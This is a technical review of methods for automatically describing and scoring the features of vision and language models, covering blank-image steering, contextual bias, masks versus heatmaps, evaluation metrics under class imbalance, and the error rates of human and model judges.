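The scoring may also undervalue hard negatives, which are inactive images that closely resemble the active ones. If most of the inactive test images have little in common with the active ones, "dog" will predict a feature for dogs in snow almost as well as "dog in snow" does. An explainer that used hard negatives to find the narrower label would then score only slightly higher. The table is therefore good evidence about which images help a model write a label that separates active images from typical inactive ones, but weaker evidence about how much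 hard negatives help.

#### Known attributes

Meissen and colleagues checked the whole procedure on 14 facial attributes recorded when the faces were generated. For each attribute, they trained a simple classifier on the vision model's summaries and treated its output as a feature. Labels written from random real images scored 85.2%, labels written from synthetic pairs scored 87.5%, and the attributes' true names scored 88.2%. The true names scored below 100% partly because the classifiers were imperfect.

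The researchers take this as evidence that the explainer recovers known concepts and that the score measures label quality. Most of the labels were right, including those for "eyeglasses" and "beard". But the explainer labeled "red lipstick" as "Dark/Black Lipstick" and "dark hair" as "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)". The labels' average score differs from that of the true names by 3 points. Over 14 attributes, that is 42 points in total, which two or three badly wrong labels could account for, so the close averages don't mean that every label is nearly right.

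The score also can't rule out a label for something that usually accompanies the true concept. In an appendix, the researchers estimate that such a label gets an F1 of about

c × φ

where φ is the score that the true label would get and c is the overlap between the two concepts. For simplicity, they assume that precision and recall are equal, and that the feature's errors are unrelated to the errors in the label. If the true label would score 0.95 and the wrong one overlaps with it by 0.8, the wrong label scores 0.76. A correct label for a less consistent feature could score exactly the same.

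Features from a sparse autoencoder are also harder to label than these attributes. For 281 of about 510 face features, neither the label from random images nor the label from synthetic pairs scored above 75%. Some of these features may have no short description, and others may have one that the explainer failed to find.

### Steering a blank image

A model that describes a feature from example images can name something that merely accompanies the feature's true trigger. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, tried generating descriptions without examples. They used vision-language models, in which a vision encoder converts an image into lists of numbers and a language model uses those numbers to answer questions about the image. They gave the model a plain white image, added one feature's direction, multiplied by a constant,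 to the encoder's numbers at every position, and asked the language model to describe the highlighted element in the image. If the direction stands for branches, the model should describe branches, although the image contains none.

The researchers tested this on Gemma 3 and InternVL3, using sparse autoencoders with 8,192 features. For comparison, they gave the same models five top-activating images per feature, with either a mask or a heatmap. The mask blacked out every patch where the feature was inactive, while the heatmap left the whole picture visible under a green overlay. They also combined the methods by showing the model the five images while adding the feature's direction to the encoder.

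They scored the descriptions in four ways:

- Intersection over union compares the patches where the feature is active with the regions that a separate model outlines when given the description. It uses top-activating images from a new collection.
- AUC compares the feature's activations on random photographs with those on pictures that an image generator draws from the description.
- Generated activation is the feature's average activation on the generated pictures.
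- CLIP similarity compares the description with the active regions of the top-activating images.

The table gives the averages for a middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder:

| Method | Intersection over union | AUC | Generated activation | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image with steering | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.324 | 0.186 |
| Five images with masks | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.330 | 0.190 |
| Five images with heatmaps | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.364 | 0.187 |
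| Combined, with masks | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.461 | 0.193 |
| Combined, with heatmaps | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.505 | 0.189 |

Steering a blank image matched masked images on intersection over union but did worse on AUC. The combined method was clearly better than images alone at producing descriptions whose generated pictures activate the feature, for InternVL3 too. In a later layer of Gemma 3, however, steering a blank image had the highest intersection over union, at 0.204, and with heatmaps the combined method scored slightly lower than images alone on both intersection over union and CLIP similarity. These figures, reported by Ferrando and colleagues, don't support their claim that the combined method was best on every measure in every layer they tested.

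As a control, the researchers steered with random directions of the same length. The average generated activation fell from 0.353 to 0.008 and the AUC from 0.691 to 0.439, so the descriptions do depend on the feature. But CLIP similarity fell only from 0.186 to 0.179, so small differences in that column mean little.

Without steering, the largest version of Gemma 3 described the white image as a stylized bird in flight, while two smaller versions correctly called it blank. An explainer can evidently invent content when given an unusual input, so a steered description that mentions birds is worth checking. The largest version still gave the best descriptions with steering, as both AUC and generated activation rose with the size of the language model.

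Steering a feature on a blank image requires no collection of photographs and little computation, so it is an easy way to get a second description for comparison. Descriptions written from top-activating images scored higher when they resembled the steered description of the same feature. Steering was also useful for textures and other simple patterns, producing descriptions such as "Blurred, out-of-focus background creating a sense of depth." But when Ferrando and colleagues kept the best of the three methods' descriptions for each feature and required modest minimum scores, about 5,000 of 7,690 features passed, and the remaining third had no adequate description from any method.

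### Background features described as animals

One feature in the study seems to respond to branches. The explainer wrote "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" when given the feature's top-activating images, and "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries" when given a blank image with steering. The combined method gave "Flowering tree branch". Ferrando and colleagues call the error in the first description contextual bias, in which the explainer names a prominent object that often appears alongside the true trigger.

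To study it, they selected the 300 features with the largest difference in intersection over union between steering and top-activating images. They then counted how often a feature that steering had described as background received a description of an animal from another method:

| Method | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five images with masks | 23 (7.7%) | 19 (6.3%) |
| Five images with heatmaps | 125 (41.7%) | 125 (41.7%) |
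| Combined, with masks | 12 (4.0%) | 13 (4.3%) |
| Combined, with heatmaps | 116 (38.7%) | 117 (39.0%) |

The percentages here are the counts divided by 300. For Gemma 3 with heatmaps, the paper gives 47.7% in both the table and the text, but 125 out of 300 is 41.7%. The error affects Ferrando and colleagues' conclusion that the combined method reduces the bias. Their printed percentages suggest a drop of 9 points, but the drop calculated from the counts is only 3 points, from 125 features to 116. With masks, the number fell by about half for Gemma 3, but it was small to begin with.

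The difference between heatmaps and masks is much larger. A mask removes all or most of the bird, whereas a heatmap leaves it visible, so the explainer has to use the colouring to ignore the most noticeable thing in the picture.

These figures don't measure how common contextual bias is. The 300 features are about 4% of those in use, and the researchers chose them because the methods disagreed. The paper also lists zero errors for steering, but this is because the researchers used the steered description to define what was background. High overlap with the active regions supports that standard for many of these features, but it doesn't show that steering is free of bias in general.

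Heatmaps also scored higher than masks on AUC (0.791 versus 0.723 in the middle layer of Gemma 3), despite producing many more of these errors. AUC may miss the errors because an image generator given "bird perched on a branch" draws a branch as well as a bird. The branch activates the feature, so the description gets a high score even though its main noun is wrong. Intersection over union is more likely to reveal the error, because a model asked to outline the bird will mark the wrong region. Masks scored higher on that measure.

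### Heatmaps, masks and plain images

Other researchers have found that heatmaps help. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding heatmap overlays typically raised F1 by about 0.2. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figure in the same words. The two papers describe the same procedure and come from largely the same group at Oxford, so they count as one finding.

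That finding is preliminary. It appears in one sentence about "early results" in an appendix, without the number of features or a table of scores. The features were also of a different kind. They came from the language model inside a vision-language model, and many responded to spatial relations such as "on top of". The explainer, GPT-4o-mini, received up to five examples, each with an image and a question. Attention heads are the parts of the model that move information between positions, and the overlays showed where the heads that contributed most to the feature attended, not where the feature itself was active.

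The judge also received overlays when it tested the descriptions, so part of the gain could come from easier judging rather than better descriptions. The inactive test examples were random, so the judge rarely had to distinguish the true trigger from its usual surroundings.

The two results are compatible because Naghashyar and colleagues compared overlays with plain images, whereas Ferrando and colleagues compared overlays with masks. An overlay can help an explainer find the relevant region but be less effective than a mask at keeping the explainer from naming the bird. A description with contextual bias can still have a high F1. If birds appear in most photographs that activate the branch feature and in few random ones, "bird" will separate the two groups well.

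Masks can hide whatever activated a feature, because in later layers of a transformer the active patch doesn't always contain it. For the CLIP feature that Han and colleagues called "Despair", a mask could show the explainer only a patch of floor and hide both the spilled pills and the frowning face. Masks can also make an object unrecognizable by removing its surroundings.

Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) make this second criticism in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*. They kept the masks but also gave the explainer a question and answer about each image. They then used CLIP to check how often a description matched its source images better than any other description the method had produced. The rate rose from 15% with masked images alone to 45% with the added text.

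Much of that gain could have other causes. The new method described far fewer features. It produced 470 visual descriptions and 132 that covered both images and text, while the older method produced 1,391. It may have skipped the difficult features, and each description competed with fewer others. On a broader test that sorted the descriptions into categories such as "object" and "colour", the two methods scored almost the same. The added text could also introduce contextual bias, because a question about the bird would direct the explainer towards the bird even when the mask had removed it.

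A direct comparison would give one explainer the same randomly chosen features under three conditions, with plain images, with heatmaps and with masks. The judge would then apply each description to new, unmarked photographs. For the branch feature, these should include birds on open water and branches without birds. If the feature activates only on the branches, the description "bird" will give wrong predictions for both groups, however well it fitted the original images.

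## Which scores reward an accurate description?

To score a description, a judge decides which photographs it fits, and a formula compares those decisions with the feature's activations. The score depends heavily on the formula. For example, the invented feature is active on 100 of 10,000 photographs, all of dogs in snow. The description "dog" scores 0.98 on one common formula and 0.44 on another, although both have a maximum of 1. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 of these formulas, or metrics, and found that most can't reliably distinguish a correct description from one that is much too broad or much too narrow.

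### Two lists of numbers

Most scoring methods have the same structure, which Oikarinen and colleagues call NeuronEval. It consists of two lists with one entry per image, and a metric s that compares them:

a = (a₁, …, aₙ), the feature's activations

c = (c₁, …, cₙ), where cᵢ is 1 if the description fits image i and 0 if it doesn't

score = s(a, c)

An entry of c can also be a probability, and the entries can stand for pixels or words instead of whole images. Oikarinen and colleagues fitted 19 existing methods into this form. The methods differ in the metric, the probing set, what each entry stands for, and who or what supplies c. The framework leaves out methods that compare a description's wording with a human description, including the one the MILAN researchers used. Oikarinen and colleagues consider such methods unreliable because the comparison relies on the assumption that every feature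 has one correct description in words.

Many researchers ask crowd workers whether a description fits a feature's top-activating images. In this notation, the result is:

score = (active images that the description fits) / (active images)

This score is recall. Its formula doesn't include inactive images, so the method takes little compute, but a broader description can never score lower than a narrower one.

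Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. In their example, a feature is active only on the three pets. Recall is 1 for both "pet" and "animal", even though "animal" is too broad. "Dog" and "cat" are too narrow, but their precision is 1, the same as for "pet". Intersection over union is 1 only for "pet". It is 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

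### Common metrics

Researchers also use several metrics that take inactive images into account:

- Accuracy is the share of all images on which the description and the feature agree. They agree if the description fits an active image or doesn't fit an inactive one.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the active images that the description fits and the inactive images that it doesn't fit.
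- AUC is the probability that the description fits a random active image better than a random inactive one, counting ties as half. With yes-or-no judgments, it equals balanced accuracy. INVERT's AUC instead compares the activations of images with and without a label, and Oikarinen and colleagues call that version inverse AUC.
- The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is most useful when the judge gives graded scores. We lower the score needed to count as fitting, one step at a time. At each step k, we multiply the gain in recall by the precision, and then we add up the results: Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) · Pₖ.
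- Mean activation difference is the average activation on images that the description fits, minus the average on all other images.
- Correlation measures how closely the two lists rise and fall together: (1/n) · Σ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (σₐ · σ_c). Here ā and c̄ are the averages of the lists, and σₐ and σ_c are their standard deviations.
- Cosine similarity is the same calculation without subtracting the averages: Σ aᵢcᵢ / (‖a‖ · ‖c‖).

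The table shows these scores for three descriptions of the feature for dogs in snow. For simplicity, the feature's activation is 1 on the 100 active photographs and 0 on the rest. "Dog" fits all 100 and 400 others, while "husky in snow" fits 40 of the 100 and no others.

| Metric | "Dog" | "Husky in snow" | "Dog in snow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.96 | 0.994 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy and AUC | 0.98 | 0.70 | 1 |
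| Inverse AUC | 0.60 | 0.997 | 1 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.20 | 0.994 | 1 |
| AUPRC | 0.20 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.45 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Correlation | 0.44 | 0.63 | 1 |

Every metric gives the correct description the highest score, so the important difference between the metrics is how much lower they score wrong descriptions. A few mistakes by the judge could hide a gap of only 0.02 or 0.006.

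Accuracy is the least informative score. A description that fits nothing in the collection, such as "unicorn", gets 0.99 because it is right about all 9,900 inactive photographs. That beats "dog", which identifies half of what is needed to activate the feature. Balanced accuracy gives "unicorn" only 0.5, but it barely penalizes "dog" because the 400 inactive photographs of dogs are only 4% of all inactive photographs.

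Mean activation difference and correlation are closely related, but only correlation clearly penalizes "husky in snow". When the judgments are yes or no,

correlation = (mean activation difference) × √(p(1 − p)) / σₐ

where p is the share of images that the description fits. The square root grows with p until the description fits half of the images. A narrow description therefore can't get a high correlation just by being right about a few photographs. For "husky in snow", p is 0.004 and σₐ is about 0.0995, so the formula multiplies the difference of 0.994 by 0.63.

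### Half top images and half random images

Judging 10,000 photographs is expensive, so researchers usually test a description on a small sample. A random sample works badly for rare features. If we draw 50 of the 10,000 photographs at random, there is about a 60% chance that none activates the feature. Many researchers therefore use top-and-random sampling, in which half the images come from those that activate the feature most strongly and half are chosen at random.

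This sampling hides the fault in "dog". Suppose the test uses 25 of the active photographs and 25 random ones. Only 4% of the photographs in the collection show a dog but don't activate the feature, so the random half will contain about one of them on average, and none 36% of the time. If it contains one, and no active photographs, the correlation is 0.96 for "dog" and about 0.50 for "husky in snow". In the full collection, the correlations are 0.44 and 0.63, so the sampling reverses the order of the two descriptions.

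Researchers have found similar errors in language models. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation covering every use of "stop" still got a high score from an automated method that depended mostly on recall. The problem became more severe as features became sparser and more specific. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL were active on all the texts that matched their explanations and on no others. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the mismatch between these error rates and the explanations' high scores to the top-and-random sampling used in scoring.

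A balanced test can have the same weakness even if it doesn't use the most extreme activations. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used up to 64 active and 64 inactive texts per feature and reported balanced accuracy. One feature scored 0.84 with a description that began "Structural elements in discourse" and also mentioned prepositional phrases, which appear in most English text. Such a broad description may be right, but 0.84 isn't convincing unless the test includes difficult inactive examples.

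*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) considers a large random sample the true test of an interpretation, but warns that the random samples it used probably underestimated sparse features, which are active on few of the texts. It reports scores for both kinds of sample.

#### Correcting the sample

A researcher can include extra active images without distorting the result by weighting each image by the number of images it represents. In the example, each of the 25 active photographs represents 4, and each of the 25 inactive ones represents 396. If one of the inactive photographs shows a dog, it counts as 396 errors, and the estimated correlation for "dog" is again 0.44. The estimate is still uncertain, though. It would be 1 if the sample contained no inactive photographs of dogs, and 0.32 if it contained two.

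In their later crowd study, Oikarinen and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by showing raters more of the images likely to affect the correlation most. They used the activations and a preliminary guess from SigLIP to predict which images these were, and weighted the answers accordingly. This took about one-thirtieth as many ratings as random sampling for the same error. Having three people judge every image in the collection would have cost about $600 per description, whereas two ratings of 90 images cost $0.72 in the final study.

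#### Hard negatives

Replacing the random photographs with hard negatives, such as 25 dogs on grass, also shows that "dog" is too broad. "Dog" now fits all 50 photographs, so its balanced accuracy falls to 0.5, the same as guessing, while "dog in snow" still gets 1. But "snow" also gets 1, because every active photograph contains snow and none of the others does. The test therefore needs hard negatives for each part of the description, including snow without dogs. Even then, it doesn't measure the description's precision in ordinary use, because we chose how many hard negatives to include.

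Features similar to the one under study can provide hard negatives automatically. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests descriptions of language model features on two sets of inactive texts. One is random, and the other contains up to 50 texts on which a feature with a similar direction is active. McCann proposes a related method called discrimination scoring:

1. Find the features whose active texts overlap most with those of the feature under study, measured by intersection over union.
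2. Pair texts that activate the feature with texts taken from each similar feature.
3. Ask a judge how well the description fits each text.
4. Report the share of pairs in which it fits the text for the right feature better.

If two features respond to different kinds of plural noun, "plural nouns" will score poorly on this test even if it is true of both. McCann also suggests a correction that takes less computation: dividing a description's ordinary score by the number of features that share it. This seems too crude to rely on, because with 101 features labelled "plural nouns", a score of 0.9 would fall to about 0.009 whether the label was wrong or merely incomplete.

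### Deleting and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the metrics by damaging correct descriptions and checking whether their scores fell. In the missing-labels test, they make a description too narrow by deleting about half of its labels:

cᵢ⁻ = cᵢ with probability 0.5, and 0 otherwise

In the extra-labels test, they make it too broad by adding labels to random images:

cᵢ⁺ = 1 if cᵢ = 1; if cᵢ = 0, it becomes 1 with probability m/(n − m)

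Here n is the number of images, and the correct description fits m of them. The new description fits about 2m. For "dog in snow", the tests would delete about 50 of the 100 labels, or add about 100 wrong ones.

The researchers then rescale each metric to run from 0 to 1 and calculate the change in score:

Δs = s(a, c⁻ or c⁺) − s(a, c)

A decrease counts only if Δs is below −0.001. To pass, a metric has to show a decrease for more than 90% of features in both tests. It has to meet this threshold for real features and also for ideal ones, whose simulated activations match the correct labels exactly. The real features come from eight groups, six in image models and two in language models. The ideal ones are active on 0.01% to 49.9% of inputs.

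The table gives the percentage of features for which the score fell, averaged over the groups or activation frequencies.

| Metric | Missing labels, real | Missing labels, ideal | Extra labels, real | Extra labels, ideal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 100 | 99.3 | 100 | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | Pass |
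| F1 | 93.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | Pass |
| Intersection over union | 93.6 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | Pass |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99.2 | 100 | 95.6 | 89.5 | Borderline |
| WPMI | 95.9 | 100 | 58.8 | 100 | Borderline |
| Recall | 98.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 100 | 53.7 | 60.0 | Fail |
| AUC | 95.0 | 100 | 59.2 | 60.0 | Fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8 | 100 | 60.3 | 43.6 | Fail |
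| Rank correlation, top-and-random | 80.0 | 100 | 59.8 | 19.7 | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7 | 0 | 99.8 | 100 | Fail |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2 | 60.0 | 99.5 | 100 | Fail |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8 | 60.0 | 100 | 100 | Fail |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8 | 60.0 | 99.3 | 100 | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 60.0 | 70.4 | 69.7 | Fail |
| Rank correlation | 64.1 | 67.2 | 49.2 | 44.1 | Fail |

The "inverse" versions swap the roles of the two lists by treating the feature as a detector for the description. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its rank. It does badly because most of the ranked images neither activate the feature nor fit the description. Precision falls for nearly half of the real features when labels are deleted at random, but this is due to chance, because the deletions move precision slightly up or down and don't change it on average.

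The result of WPMI, a family of formulas that includes the one in CLIP-Dissect, depends on how strongly the researcher penalizes descriptions that fit many images. Broad descriptions lowered its score for no features in three of the eight groups and for more than 99% of features in three others. Inverse AUPRC fell short only for ideal features active on about half of all inputs.

The five passes are averages, and some are less secure than others. In a network trained to recognize scenes, removing labels lowered F1 and intersection over union for only 57% of output neurons, and AUPRC for 84%. Correlation and cosine similarity fell for more than 97% of neurons in every group. The results for hidden neurons are also biased toward intersection over union and F1. The correct labels for those neurons are unknown, so the researchers used the label with the highest intersection over union. As expected,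 damaging that label nearly always lowered intersection over union.

Errors in real descriptions are rarely random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test with broader categories from the WordNet dictionary, using the 1,000 output neurons of a vision transformer. Scores on all five passing metrics still fell for more than 99% of neurons. The researchers call the results essentially identical, but some of the failing metrics did much better. Balanced accuracy fell for 65% of neurons, up from 0% in the random test, and AUC fell for 52%, up from 17%. This is probably because the next broader category often contains far more than twice as many images. The random test therefore exaggerates how often these metrics would miss a real mistake, though they would still miss many.

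### The effect of rare features

Most of the failures occur because features are inactive on nearly all images, a situation that statisticians call class imbalance. Suppose a feature is active on a share γ of the images and the correct description fits exactly those. The extra-labels test adds γn wrong images, but there are (1 − γ)n inactive images to spread them over. Balanced accuracy therefore falls by only

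γ / (2(1 − γ))

which approaches zero as the feature becomes rarer. Precision falls from 1 to 0.5 however rare the feature is, so F1 always falls by a third. The next table shows how much each score drops for an ideal feature when its description fits twice as many images as it should.

| Share of images that activate the feature | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Correlation, top-and-random | Correlation | F1 |
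|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.148 | 0.333 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.147 | 0.333 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | Under 0.0001 | Under 0.0001 | 0.146 | 0.333 |

The correlations here are on the rescaled range from 0 to 1, so the drops are half as large as on the usual range from −1 to 1.

Missing labels cause the same problem for mean activation difference. "Husky in snow" doesn't fit 60 of the active photographs, but it also doesn't fit 9,900 inactive ones, so the average activation of all the photographs it doesn't fit is only 0.006. This also explains the many scores of 60% for ideal features. The researchers tried five activation frequencies, and these metrics worked at the three highest but failed at 0.1% and 0.01%.

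Sparse autoencoders are especially affected because their training encourages features to be active rarely. If a feature is active on one image in a thousand and its description fits those images plus nine times as many others, balanced accuracy is still above 0.995. More metrics passed in the two groups of bird-attribute features, probably because each attribute is present in at least 5% of the images. Choosing a metric based on those two groups alone would therefore be misleading.

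These results don't mean that AUC is always a poor choice for rare outcomes. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* against the common belief that AUPRC is the better metric whenever the data are imbalanced. They found no general advantage in their mathematical analysis, and they warn that AUPRC can favour improvements for groups in which positive cases are more common. The AUC of 0.98 for "dog" correctly measures how well the word separates a typical active photograph from a typical inactive one. But someone who reads the label will expect a new photograph of a dog to activate the feature, and that happens only 20% of the time. AUPRC suits descriptions because it reflects this error, but it may not be better for other uses.

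### Features with known concepts

The damage tests measure whether a score falls, but a researcher also needs the right description to score higher than the alternatives. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison, mostly on output neurons, for which training determines the correct label. They scored every combination of feature and label, more than a million pairs, and checked whether the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. They measured this with AUPRC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

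| Metric | Average over ten groups |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 |
| F1 and intersection over union | 0.81 |
| Precision | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 |
| AUC | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 0.72 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.70 |
| Recall | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.66 |
| Rank correlation | 0.09 |

The averages don't show how much a metric's score depends on the competing labels. For the 1,000 output neurons of one vision transformer, nearly every metric scored above 0.99 when the list contained only the 1,000 specific categories. The researchers then added 400 broader categories, both as features and as labels. Recall fell from 0.999 to 0.083, mean activation difference from 0.999 to 0.187, and top-and-random correlation from 0.999 to 0.437. Ordinary correlation fell only to 0.940. A weak metric can therefore seem reliable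 if the list contains no descriptions that are too broad or too narrow.

The source of the labels also affects which metric is best. Correlation came first or tied for first in most groups with human labels. In all three groups where SigLIP supplied the labels, AUPRC came first, with scores of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.87 compared with 0.97, 0.70 and 0.83 for correlation. This is a reason to report both metrics when a model supplies the labels. It isn't clear how far these results apply to hidden features, which aren't trained to predict a given label and may not match any single concept.

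### Published rankings under different metrics

Changing the metric can change which labelling method seems best. Crowd workers who saw only top-activating images rated Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions above CLIP-Dissect's. A later crowd study by Oikarinen and colleagues instead measured correlation over the full range of activations. The two methods scored about the same on ResNet-50, and CLIP-Dissect scored clearly higher on a vision transformer. The later study used a different language model for Describe-and-Dissect, so the metric may not explain the whole change. All five methods in that study had low average correlations, between 0.12 and 0.19.

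The *LINE* researchers acknowledge that neither AUC nor mean activation difference passes both damage tests. They therefore reported correlation on real photographs alongside their scores from generated images, which have biases of their own. The *Contrastive Semantic Projection* researchers did the same, noting that a neuron with a high average activation on images of its label may respond just as strongly to many other things. These are *LINE*'s averages over six combinations of network and training data:

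| Method | Inverse AUC, generated images | Correlation, real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

LINE ranks first on both, but Describe-and-Dissect rises from last to second, even though a software fault affected its results on two of the six networks. Describe-and-Dissect had the highest correlation on the two networks trained to recognize scenes.

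An AUC of 0.95 alongside a correlation of 0.047 suggests that the labels describe something that activates the feature strongly but predict little of its behaviour on ordinary photographs. However, correlations from different studies are not directly comparable. CLIP-Dissect got 0.033 here for a late layer of ResNet-50, and 0.190 for the same layer in Oikarinen and colleagues' automated comparison. Both studies used SigLIP as the judge, so the difference probably comes from how they processed its scores.

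### Errors that a good metric can miss

Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity, for example, passes both tests but depends on a feature's average activation, which has no functional importance because the next layer can cancel it out. If we add 1 to every activation of the feature for dogs in snow, the cosine similarity for "dog in snow" falls from 1 to 0.20, while "photograph", which fits every image, gets 0.995. When the researchers added 1 to the activations of a set of bird-attribute features, cosine similarity's score in the known-concept comparison fell from 0.90 to 0.04. Correlation was unaffected because it subtracts the averages first.

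Correlation can't make up for a poor probing set either. "Sled" gets a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.44 for "dog" and 0.63 for "husky in snow", and the other four passing metrics also score it above both. The set contains no sleds without dogs, so no formula can reveal the mistake.

A single score also doesn't show what is wrong with a description. A correlation of 0.44 could come from a description that is too broad, one that is too narrow, or a judge who makes many mistakes. Precision and recall are unreliable on their own, but reporting them with the correlation would help readers tell whether a description is too broad or too narrow.

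All 18 metrics compare a description only with what activates the feature, so "dog in snow" could score 1 on every metric even if the network never used the feature to classify anything. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), an updated version of the crowd study, has the same limitation.

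## Who decides whether a description fits an image?

No metric can correct a judge's mistakes about which images a description fits. For rare concepts, an error rate common among crowd workers lowers a perfect description's correlation from 1 to 0.13.

### Six kinds of judge

| Judge | What it can assess | Cost | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset labels | Only concepts on the label list | Nothing if the labels exist, a lot for each new one | Objects that nobody labelled count as absent |
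| Crowd workers | Any phrase in everyday language | About $0.004 per answer | Inattention, unfamiliar terms |
| Experts | Technical phrases too | Much more per answer | Few, but they can judge only small samples |
| Image-text similarity model | Any short phrase, compared with the whole image | About 20 minutes on one GPU for 50,000 images | A high score for a related scene, weak results on some concepts |
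| Segmentation model | Where in the image a phrase applies | One run per image and phrase | Trouble with anything that has no clear outline |
| Multimodal model | Full sentences, including relations such as "on top of" | One run or paid request per image | Errors it may share with the explainer |

People's error rates depend a lot on how carefully they work. In a validation test for *Beyond Top Activations*, Mechanical Turk workers judged whether known ImageNet categories were present in photographs, and about 23% of their answers were wrong. Their agreement was 0.395 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Three of the researchers, judging images for the same ten features, reached 0.774. The researchers specialize in neural networks, not animals, so the difference probably reflects care more than knowledge. Some of the workers' apparent errors may be mistakes in ImageNet's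 labels, which served as the correct answers.

An image-text model makes a different kind of error, because it detects some concepts much better than others. The researchers measured how well SigLIP could detect the concepts belonging to 2,048 features. Its AUC was at least 0.99 for about half of them, but below 0.6, which is close to guessing, for about a tenth. An average over many descriptions hides these failures, and a researcher who cares about one feature can't assume that SigLIP can detect its concept.

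### False positives for rare concepts

Suppose "dog in snow" fits 100 of 10,000 photographs, and a rater gives the wrong answer 23% of the time. The rater says "yes" to 77 of the 100 photographs that fit and to 2,277 of the 9,900 that don't, so only about 3% of the "yes" answers are right.

We can also calculate the highest correlation that a perfect description could get from such answers. If p is the share of images that the description really fits, and e is the error rate, the rater says "yes" to a share q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. The correlation is then:

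r = (1 − 2e) · √(p(1 − p)) / √(q(1 − q))

The table gives the results for several error rates and numbers of raters, with a majority vote when there is more than one.

| Error rate of each rater | Raters per image | Correct "yes" | False "yes" | Share of "yes" that is right | Correlation for a perfect description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 1 | 77 | 2,277 | 3% | 0.13 |
| 23% | 3 | 87 | 1,330 | 6% | 0.21 |
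| 23% | 9 | 97 | 346 | 22% | 0.45 |
| 13% | 1 | 87 | 1,287 | 6% | 0.21 |
| 13% | 3 | 95 | 458 | 17% | 0.39 |

If the concept were in half of the photographs, a single rater with a 23% error rate would give a correlation of 0.54. Errors lower the correlation so much here because there are 99 photographs without the concept for every one with it, and a rater can wrongly say "yes" to any of those 99.

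These figures assume that raters err equally often on every image. That is probably too pessimistic, since few people would mistake a spoon for a dog. But extra raters help less when errors are concentrated on difficult images. If all three raters mistake a wolf for a dog, the majority vote will also be wrong.

### Choosing images and pooling ratings

Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the cost of reliable ratings in two ways. The first is importance sampling, in which SigLIP's guesses guide the choice of images. The ideal probability of choosing an image x is proportional to

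|a(x) − ā| · |c(x) − c̄|

where a is the activation, c is 1 if the description fits and 0 if it doesn't, and ā and c̄ are their averages. SigLIP's guesses stand in for c. The researchers chose 80% of the images in this way and 20% at random, so that every image had some chance of selection.

For concepts that SigLIP detected almost perfectly, this sampling method reduced the error in the estimated correlation from 68% to 9% with 180 images. For concepts on which SigLIP was close to guessing, the error was about 27% with either this method or random sampling. Overall, the method needed about one-thirteenth as many images as random sampling. The 2025 version of the study had reported a reduction of about thirtyfold.

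The second technique replaces the majority vote with a probability. Bayes' rule combines the ratings with a prior, which is the probability that the description fits before anyone has looked:

P(fits | ratings) = P(ratings | fits) · P(fits) / P(ratings)

With a prior of 5% and an error rate of 23%, three "yes" answers out of three give a 66% probability that the description fits the image. Two out of three give only 15%, although a majority vote would count that image as a full "yes". In the example of dogs in snow, pooling three ratings into a probability this way raises the correlation for a perfect description from 0.21 to about 0.35.

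Together, the two techniques cut the cost of a study of 1,000 descriptions from about $90,000 to $2,160, which paid for three ratings of 180 images per description.

The prior can also come from a model. Using SigLIP's estimate for each image, instead of 5% for every image, lowered the error further in the researchers' tests, but it gives SigLIP a lot of influence. If its estimate is 0.1%, three people who all say "yes" raise the probability only to about 4%. If its estimate is 90%, three people who all say "no" still leave it at 19%.

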